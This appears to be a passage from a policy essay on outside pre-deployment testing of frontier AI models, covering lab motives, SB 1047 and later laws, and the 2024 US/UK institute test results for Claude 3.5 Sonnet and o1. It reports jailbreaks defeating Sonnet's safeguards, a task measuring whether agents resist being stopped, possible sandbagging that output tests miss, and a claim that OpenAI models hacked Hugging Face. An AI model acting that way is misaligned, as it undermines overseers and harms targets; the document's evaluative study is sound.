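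That saves a lot of work when expert testers are scarce. But the developer would do the screening, so outsiders might never look at a model that the screening wrongly cleared. A fast automated test also leaves little room for elicitation, and a model's score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement for releasing a model widely, but it wanted practice runs first because nobody yet knew which standards to apply. It argued that tests needed to be both accurate and easy to run, since inaccurate tests would achieve nothing and difficult ones would favour rich companies. It also thought governments should directly run only a few tests, mainly on national security.

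The essay also acknowledges a commercial motive. Anthropic thought a major accident or misuse would probably bring "extreme, knee-jerk regulatory actions", and that the resulting rules would be stifling and ineffective. It is hard to tell from the essay whether the company feared a disaster itself or only the laws that would follow one.

Anthropic's earlier conduct is better evidence of sincerity. In June 2023, before the White House commitments, it urged the government to require outside red-teaming, which would have bound Anthropic too. But by April 2024 it had still not given the UK institute an unreleased model. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The company gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet within about two months, so the difficulty seems to have been real but temporary.

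### The reporting duty of October 2023

Washington already had one binding rule. President Biden's executive order, as the Federal Register (2023) prints it, used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report:

- their training plans
- who held the models' weights and how they protected them
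- the results of red-teaming

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over events and self-replication, but a company that had run none had no results to report. The reporting section did not require companies to let outsiders test their models.

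The order still gave labs a reason to work with NIST, which would write the guidance and house the US institute. A lab that helped the institute develop tests could influence the tests whose results it would later have to report.

### California's bill

In 2024, the California Legislature was considering a stricter law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It addressed "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

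Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked the developer's compliance each year, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted report.

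The bill required outside audits but let the developer's own staff do all the testing. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. The limit rose to 30% for later violations.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote to California politicians on 21 August, eight days before the institute announced its agreements. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California AI Legislation*, Anthropic had earlier asked for major cuts to the bill, including removing a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and penalties where there was no harm or imminent risk. Legislators accepted many of its requests. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not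 certain. It still worried about how the state would shape audits and about the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm occurred.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that national security was a federal responsibility, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). His reply was largely fair, since OpenAI objected mainly to a state acting at all.

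Both companies mentioned the US institute, OpenAI to argue against a state law and Anthropic to support one. OpenAI listed it among the federal bodies that could handle these dangers better than California. Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time. It expected the institute to draw on its work with Anthropic and other companies to write guidance that California could use in its own rules.

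The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The Senate gave final approval on the 29th, the day the institute announced the agreements. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic to share AI models with US government* (2024) reported the two events together. It also quoted Sam Altman saying it was "important" to regulate at the national level, which AFP took as veiled criticism of the bill.

The vote itself cannot have caused the agreements, because Altman had said on 1 August that OpenAI was working on one. But Anthropic had already been negotiating over the bill for weeks, so state law was a threat during at least some of the talks.

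Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He did not rule out a California law, but wanted one based on evidence, and cited the US institute's forthcoming guidance as an example of the right approach. He did not mention the agreements with the labs.

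### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but this duty did not apply until August 2025, and companies could meet it with their own staff.

In Britain, Labour won the July election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, had earlier favoured a law requiring companies to share test results with the UK institute. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. By late 2026 the institute still relied on companies to grant it access voluntarily.

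None of these laws or proposals would have required a company to give an unreleased model to the US institute, so the labs did not sign to get ahead of a coming requirement. If pending law influenced their decision, it was because cooperation might make legislators less eager to act, or because the institute's guidance would help shape the rules. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to consider that guidance.

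The threat of regulation soon weakened. After Newsom's veto, President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI and Anthropic still kept their agreements and renegotiated them. This is some evidence that fear of regulation was not their only motive, but it is not strong, because leaving would have attracted attention and new state bills soon followed.

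### What a lab could gain

Labs also had ordinary business reasons to sign, the most obvious being trust. Anthropic's essay lists greater trust in AI systems as a benefit of outside testing, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives the same reason for the agreements the company signed in 2026. Trust was especially valuable to OpenAI in August 2024, after a summer of complaints from former staff and a letter from five senators.

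Labs also gained safety advice from government testers with expertise they could not hire. The institute's announcement mentioned no fee.

Good relations could help with sales too, though the evidence for this is thin. The Pentagon announced deals with seven AI companies for its classified networks a week before the testing agreements of May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Anthropic was not among the seven, although it had worked with the institute on testing since 2024. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

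Influence over standards is a more convincing motive. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that federal rules would help the United States lead the development of global standards, and companies that work with testers early can help decide what a normal test is. But companies could get some of that influence by joining a consortium that supported the institute, which didn't require a separate agreement to hand over unreleased models. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI all belonged to it, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A wish for influence therefore does not fully explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed separate agreements.

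But a lab that agreed to testing also risked leaks, some delay and an embarrassing result. The announced terms gave the institute no power to stop a release and no duty to publish. A company with almost any motive might accept terms that demand so little. Postponing a launch at a tester's request, or supporting a law that exposed the lab to penalties, would be stronger evidence of concern about safety. Anthropic did the second when it gave SB 1047 qualified support. OpenAI's opposition to the bill does not prove a lack of concern, since a company can sincerely think a particular bill is bad.

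### Comparing the companies

Google, Microsoft and xAI did not sign with the US institute until May 2026. They had faced the same worries as OpenAI and Anthropic about weapons, cyberattacks and unforeseen abilities. SB 1047 would also have applied to any of them that trained a large enough model, and Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint.

All the companies shared these concerns about AI safety and ethics, so the concerns alone cannot explain why only two signed in 2024. They may still have been necessary, since without them there would have been no institute to sign with. The difference must come from something that varied between companies, such as a company's values, its commercial position, or whether the institute approached it.

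Differences in commercial position may explain which labs agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies whose business depended on frontier models, so distrust of those models threatened nearly all their income. Google and Microsoft had many other products and long-standing government customers. Microsoft also relied heavily on OpenAI's models in 2024, so it may have had few major models of its own to submit.

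The labs' values explain less about why they agreed to testing than they seem to. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* reports that by June 2024 Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both kept their pledge to give the UK institute access, while it was uncertain whether OpenAI had done so before release. Judged only by their dealings with the British, Google was a leader in outside testing and OpenAI a laggard, but the American signings suggest the reverse.

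The institute's own choices could also explain the pattern. It was new and small, and may have begun with two companies because it could not handle five. Nobody outside the talks knows which companies it asked, so a late signature is not evidence that a company had refused earlier.

The circumstances of the later signings are better documented. In spring 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. On 4 May news broke that the White House was considering an executive order on safety tests for new models, and the three companies' agreements followed the next day. The news came too late to have caused the agreements, but White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans the week before, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new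 AI models* (2026) reports that a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by government was already well advanced, and cites one source who said work on it had begun before Mythos.

Google therefore had reason to expect formal vetting when it signed. Pending regulation looks like a stronger motive in 2026 than in 2024, although some facts fit this explanation less well. The administration had promised such partnerships in July 2025, and Insurance Journal describes the agreements as fulfilling that promise. Microsoft also announced an agreement with the UK institute at the same time, which a US order would not have required. Google declined to comment on its agreement, and xAI did not respond to questions.

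Five companies and two signing dates are too few to separate these causes. The comparison does rule out the simplest explanation, that the responsible labs accepted testing because the dangers had become clear. Minutes of the talks, a list of the companies the institute approached, or early drafts of the agreements would be much more informative.

### Regulatory capture and substitutes for law

Critics have accused AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms steer the rules meant to restrain them. One charge about testing is that big labs want costly tests because small rivals cannot afford them. A separate charge is that big labs offer voluntary tests to avoid binding law.

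Anthropic responded to the criticism about costs in its March essay. It conceded that a rich AI company could capture almost any policy, including some of Anthropic's own proposals. As a remedy, it proposed keeping the tests few, applying them only to the largest systems, and building up testers independent of big companies. It thought industry-led consortia were more likely to favour expensive rules.

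This is a good answer for start-ups. SB 1047's $100 million threshold, for instance, would have exempted nearly all of them. It works less well for companies that give away their models' weights, as Meta did in 2024. Anyone who downloads such a model can train its safeguards away, so it would be much harder for the model to pass a test of whether they prevent misuse. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones failed, admitted that it was "not an impartial actor" on this question and wanted legitimate third parties to settle it.

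There is firmer evidence that opponents of legislation used voluntary safety work as an argument against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 partly because it would "duplicate the federal efforts". Those efforts were largely voluntary, apart from the reporting duty. OpenAI also cited the 2023 voluntary commitments and the US institute when it opposed the bill.

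OpenAI replied that it wanted regulation, but at the federal level. It had endorsed three bills in Congress. According to its letter, one gave the institute congressional backing, one widened access to research resources and one funded AI education. All three may have been worthwhile, but the letter's descriptions include no requirement for OpenAI to test its models or let anyone else test them. Anthropic's warning that Congress would not act in time has held up better than OpenAI's hope for a federal framework, since the federal testing scheme of 2026 is still voluntary.

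The institute's existence helped opponents of SB 1047 more clearly than the agreements did. OpenAI and the Chamber had written against the bill before the agreements were public, and Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing it, so the agreements did not necessarily lead to the veto.

Critics can also point to people who move between labs and the bodies that oversee them. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US institute when it signed the 2024 agreements, later joined Anthropic. Such moves are common in a field with few experts, and nothing suggests that hers affected the terms.

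### What became law

In 2025 Anthropic observed that frontier companies still had no duty to have a safety policy or publish their tests, "and therefore not all companies do". California changed that with its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, only large developers have to publish a safety framework, and those with revenue below $500 million file a lighter report.

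*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The table shows how close each binding law comes to requiring outside testing.

| Law | Applies from | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Companies describe how they approach using outside assessors, but need not use any |
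| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Companies publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor examines each large developer every year |
| EU, AI Act | Model duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | The European Commission may evaluate a model itself |

Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The requirement revives part of SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits starting in 2026. An auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which is useful but different from having an outsider run the test. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's release.

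The European Commission's powers go furthest. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission does not have to test every model before release. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

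No American law in the table requires a government or an independent expert to test a frontier model before the public gets it. Such testing still depends on agreements like those of August 2024 and on Trump's order of June 2026, under which the government asks companies for access before release. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models the order covers and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the standard.

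The state laws may not last either. Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, and in March 2026 his administration recommended that Congress adopt a single federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). If Congress overrides the states before 2028, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit.

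## What the first government tests found

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested two models before their public release, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI. They published the results on 19 November and 18 December. On most tests the two models did about as well as models already on the market, and most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The firmest finding was that known jailbreaks defeated Sonnet's safeguards. Neither report mentions any change a company made as a result.

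### How the institutes worked

US AISI and UK AISI had access to Sonnet for a limited period before Anthropic released it on 22 October, but they did not publish how long that period was. They shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release and published their joint report four weeks after it.

The second test, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), used an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better tuned for tools might score higher. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 13 days before the report came out.

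NIST lists four methods for the Sonnet test:

- question answering, usually marked by another model
- agent tasks
- qualitative probing, in which an expert watches the model work
- red-teaming for jailbreaks

The o1 test left out red-teaming, so the institutes published nothing on the strength of o1's safeguards.

In an agent task, the testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out on an isolated computer and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. Staff first tried the tests on a practice set and fixed any faults that were holding the model back. With o1, some faults remained in the full run, so they fixed those and ran everything again.

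The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison. These comparisons were a sensible way to estimate what each release would add to the abilities people could already buy. But in November the institutes tuned their agents to the two Sonnet models to avoid underestimating the new one, which may have made OpenAI's models look worse than they were.

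US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the cyber tests, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber experts read records of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. Supporters of state testing had said companies lacked this kind of government knowledge.

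### Biology

The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and compared the models with PhD-level biologists.

| Subject | Questions | Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
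| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Planning the cloning of DNA | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |

The models could run programs with standard biology software for the sequence and cloning questions, which greatly improved their answers about sequences but had little effect on their answers about cloning. When the institute asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 matched the experts, though 33 questions are too few for a precise comparison.

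A model that is good at ruling out wrong answers can score misleadingly well on multiple-choice questions. To check for this, the US institute rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options. Scores generally fell, but many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 when the correct answer was 379.

These results reveal little about whether the models could help someone make a weapon, because the questions covered ordinary research and nobody used the models in a laboratory. The UK institute also ran its own tests of both models' biological abilities, which may have been more relevant to weapons, but it did not publish the findings.

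### Eighteen challenges against fourteen

The US institute tested cyber skills with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and passed if it succeeded at least once. In November, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. In December, o1 solved 18, and the best comparison models, o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet, solved 14 each.

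The lead of 18 to 14 looks clear, but 40 challenges are a small sample of all the challenges the institute might have used. The standard error of o1's 45% score, calculated as US AISI and UK AISI did, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 29% to 61%. For a model that solved 14, or 35%, the interval is about 20% to 50%. If the two scores came from separate sets of challenges, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 36% of the time.

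However, all the models attempted the same challenges, so it is better to compare them one challenge at a time. o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved. Against a model with 14 successes, it therefore had four gains and no losses, and the two models had the same result on the other 36 challenges. If they were equally good, each of the four differences would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all four favour the same model is

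2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125.

This is stronger evidence than the separate intervals suggest, but it doesn't meet the usual 0.05 significance threshold. To meet it, o1 would have needed six gains and no losses, which gives a p-value of 0.031.

o1 solved three cryptography challenges that the four comparison models failed on every attempt. It solved one of them in all ten attempts, so it almost certainly had an ability there that the others lacked. It solved another only once in ten attempts. If its true success rate on that challenge were 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so a repeat of the whole test could easily have produced a score of 17.

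None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

o1 had no such lead on the UK institute's 47 challenges, most of which were private. It solved 79% of those suited to a technical person without security experience, while the upgraded Sonnet solved 90%. At the next level, which then meant one to three years' experience in the field, Sonnet solved 36% in the November report and 46% in the December one. That level had only 14 challenges in November and 13 in December, so the rise was about one challenge. The December technical report gives o1's score at that level as 46% in one place and 36% in another, and the public summary uses 36%.

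Experts also gave Sonnet hints on three challenges to see how much help it needed. US AISI and UK AISI report that in one, it failed to write a working attack even with the right strategy and a partly written program. In another, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. These observations are probably more useful than a difference of one challenge, because they suggest that an attacker in late 2024 would still have had to do the hardest part themselves.

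### One model, two scores

Both reports include MLAgentBench, a public set of tasks in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning system, such as one that identifies sea animals in underwater photographs. The US institute converted each result to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

Sonnet scored 57% in November. For the December results, the institutes ran the same Sonnet again under different conditions as one of the comparison models, the best of which scored 49%.

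| | November report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the results | 9 | 8 |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 10 |
| Limit on each attempt | 60 messages | 100 messages or 120 minutes of tool use |
| Upgraded Sonnet | 57% | 49% |
| June Sonnet | 46% | 30% |
| o1-preview | Not run | 49% |
| o1 | Not run | 48% |

Sonnet averaged 58% in November on the eight shared tasks. The same model later averaged about nine points lower on them, and seven of the eight scores fell. The missing task, predicting house prices, therefore does not explain the drop.

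Neither report explains the drop. Some of it may be chance, but the new two-hour time limit may also have contributed. In November an average attempt by Sonnet used 73 minutes of tool time, so some attempts probably ran past two hours, and an attempt that ended without a submission scored zero. The largest falls were on tasks with images and time series, where training a system can take a long time. The institutes had also tuned their November agents to Sonnet but adapted the December ones to o1. Retesting Sonnet with one condition changed at a time would have shown which change mattered.

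The nine-point drop is as large as the lead that the institutes announced in November for Sonnet over the best comparison model. A score of this kind depends on the model's tools, instructions and limits as well as the model itself, so scores from different reports cannot be compared directly. Comparing Sonnet's 57% from November with o1's 48% from December would suggest that Sonnet was much better, but the two performed equally well under the same conditions.

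The November figures also contain small errors. The best comparison model scores 48% in the text but 46% in the table. GPT-4o's total of 22.5% does not match its nine task scores, which average 34%. These errors do not affect the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

The UK institute ran its own software and reasoning tasks, over half of them adapted from METR's. In November, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded on 66% of the software tasks, compared with 64% for its June version. In December, OpenAI's o1 succeeded on only 50%, compared with 67% for Sonnet. o1's trouble with tools probably lowered its score. On one test, in which an agent has to notice that a tool is faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. The newer model is unlikely to have become that much worse at reasoning.

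None of the models completed a longer data-processing task that would take an expert about six hours. Sonnet tried more approaches than the others but did not test its program on a small sample of the data first. In another task, the agent had to set up a program that would keep working after the agent shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 21% of attempts and o1 in 11%. The task measures whether a model can resist being stopped when instructed to resist. It does not measure whether a model would try to do so unprompted.

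### Sonnet's safeguards

The safeguard results were much clearer. The US institute sent Sonnet harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and used a model to grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest score. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

The UK institute reused an attack it had developed against the June version. The upgraded model complied with 78% of requests from a public set on the first try, and with 98% at least once in five tries. On a private set about crime, which the institute wrote in consultation with the Home Office, the figures were 72% and 85%. Under the attack, Sonnet's accuracy on difficult science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%, so the jailbroken model was probably still competent.

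Anthropic's upgrade had mixed effects on security. On the first try, the reused attack worked less often than the 99% it had achieved against the June version. The success rate of a second known attack rose from 25% to 36%, while a third worked less well than before. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and noted that other companies' models had shown similar weaknesses.

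Time pressure matters less for this finding than for the others, because a jailbreak that works has established that the weakness exists.

### METR's tests of the same models

METR published a report on the two models on 31 January 2025, after both were public. It had worked with the developers, and it also tested an earlier version of o1 than the one released. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

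METR's tasks cover cyberattacks, AI research, general software work and self-replication, and each takes skilled people between five minutes and eight hours. As in 2023, METR made the tasks easier than the real dangers they represent. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) places both o1 and the upgraded Sonnet above the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 30 minutes. No model reached an 80% success rate on tasks that take people longer than 20 minutes.

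Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, explain how METR arrives at such figures. They fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, which METR calls the model's "time horizon".

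Like the governments, Kwa and colleagues at METR found that o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so they gave it different supporting software. They also read 32 of o1's failed attempts and found that it had given up too early in half of them. An older GPT-4 more often failed by repeating an action that had not worked, which o1 rarely did. Unlike the UK institute, the METR team found that o1 and the upgraded Sonnet could complete some tasks that take people more than four hours. The UK set contained only one task of that length, so its result was a poor guide to long tasks.

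METR's work provides a useful second opinion, but the UK institute had borrowed many of METR's tasks, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both also faced the same basic limit, as METR's September 2024 test of o1-preview shows. METR found no advance over the best public model but could not confidently say how capable o1-preview might be with more effort.

### What the tests covered

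The two government tests addressed most of the worries of 2024, some of them only slightly.

| Worry | What the institutes tested | What they left out or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Practical biology questions | Chemistry, weapons knowledge, trials with people, the UK biology findings |
| Cyberattacks | 87 challenges, and expert probing of Sonnet | Tricking people into giving access, most work on malicious software |
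| Unforeseen abilities and models acting alone | Software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks | Any broad search for abilities nobody had named |
| Social harms | Requests for help with fraud, self-harm and other crimes, for Sonnet only | Bias and elections |
| Distrust of companies' own tests | Independent tests with published methods | A check of the companies' own results |

The coverage was best for cyberattacks and thin for weapons, at least in what the institutes published.

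The last row is relevant to the critics' case against companies. The institutes chose the questions and published enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the results and find errors. But they did not compare their findings with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so a reader cannot tell whether either company had overstated its model's safety.

### Whether the findings changed a release

The institutes gave both companies their findings before release, so the companies had some chance to respond, but neither report describes a response. The released o1 had safeguards that the tested version lacked, but OpenAI had already planned to add them.

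The jailbreak results made Sonnet's safeguards the clearest case for a change, but Anthropic released the model anyway, and the public report includes no later test of a repaired version. Anthropic could reasonably argue that withholding Sonnet would have done little to protect people, because the tests had found no large jump in dangerous abilities and rival models with similar weaknesses were already on sale. This argument becomes weaker as models become more capable.

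The tests also had no pass mark, so a company could accept every finding without changing its plans. US AISI and UK AISI warned against reading the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

The companies may have made unannounced changes, so the lack of a public example doesn't prove that the tests had no effect. A list of the differences between the tested and released versions, with the reason for each, would show whether the tests led to any changes.

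### Time, access and context

The first criticism came from the institutes, which said they had too little time. They expected users to find better techniques and more thorough jailbreaks after release, and planned further tests of public models. Short access leaves testers less time to draw out a model's full capabilities, which matters most when the model seems weak.

Raising a model's message limit does not always change its results much. On Cybench, doubling Sonnet's limit from 50 to 100 messages raised its success rate by less than one percentage point. But o1 kept solving more challenges as its limit rose, after the other models had mostly stopped improving. A fixed limit therefore put o1 at a greater disadvantage, and o1 was the model whose abilities the testers understood least.

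Casper and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Testers who see only a model's outputs have to guess which inputs will make it fail. With access to its weights, they can calculate promising attacks, train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and look for the causes of its behaviour. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents about how a company had built and tested its model. The joint reports describe tests of the models' outputs and do not mention inspecting their weights or internal workings. The US institute had a version of Sonnet without refusals, but its stated use was grading other answers.

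Companies worry that outsiders could leak the weights, and a leak could do more harm than a missed test result. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors could work under technical, physical and legal protections. An ordinary attacker sees only the outputs of a closed model, so output tests imitate that attacker fairly well, but not someone who steals the weights. They may also miss sandbagging, as METR acknowledged about its own tests of DeepSeek-V3.

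Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) went further, arguing in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output does harm depends mostly on how someone uses it. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, and a model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people. Defences against fraud therefore have to be mainly outside the model, such as in email filters. On this view, a laboratory test cannot establish that a model is safe, which was also the Ada Lovelace Institute's position.

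The institutes did not claim otherwise, and they listed broader evidence that would be needed to judge risk. The objection applies less to their capability tests than to their safeguard tests, because if a model cannot find software flaws even with good tools and expert help, it matters much less who is using it. But the MLAgentBench scores suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's point also applies to capability tests, since even a measured ability depended on the conditions around the model.

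### Limits that remain

Later testers have more and harder tasks, but models have improved faster than the tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists results on METR's AI research tasks, where the upgraded Sonnet scored 0.09 out of 1 and o1 0.07. Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored 0.97, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model.

The uncertainty also remains. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger task set, which increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

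Scores still change when the test changes, as Sonnet's did in 2024. With the new task set and software, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR ran several models on both the old and new software and found that most of the change came from the tasks and chance. The 2024 reports include no such comparison for MLAgentBench.

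METR has responded by relying less on test scores alone. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes combining tests of new models with information requested from the companies, and in 2026 METR carried out two wider risk assessments. These assessments can cover questions that no set of test tasks can answer, such as whether a company would notice its own agents doing harm, but they also make the testers more dependent on what a company chooses to share.

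Giving testers more time or deeper access before release would not address the harm a model can do before then. In January 2025, a month after the o1 report, METR called pre-deployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares such testing to crash tests for cars, which suit products that mainly endanger the buyer. A powerful model can do harm while only its developer is using it, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face in 2026.
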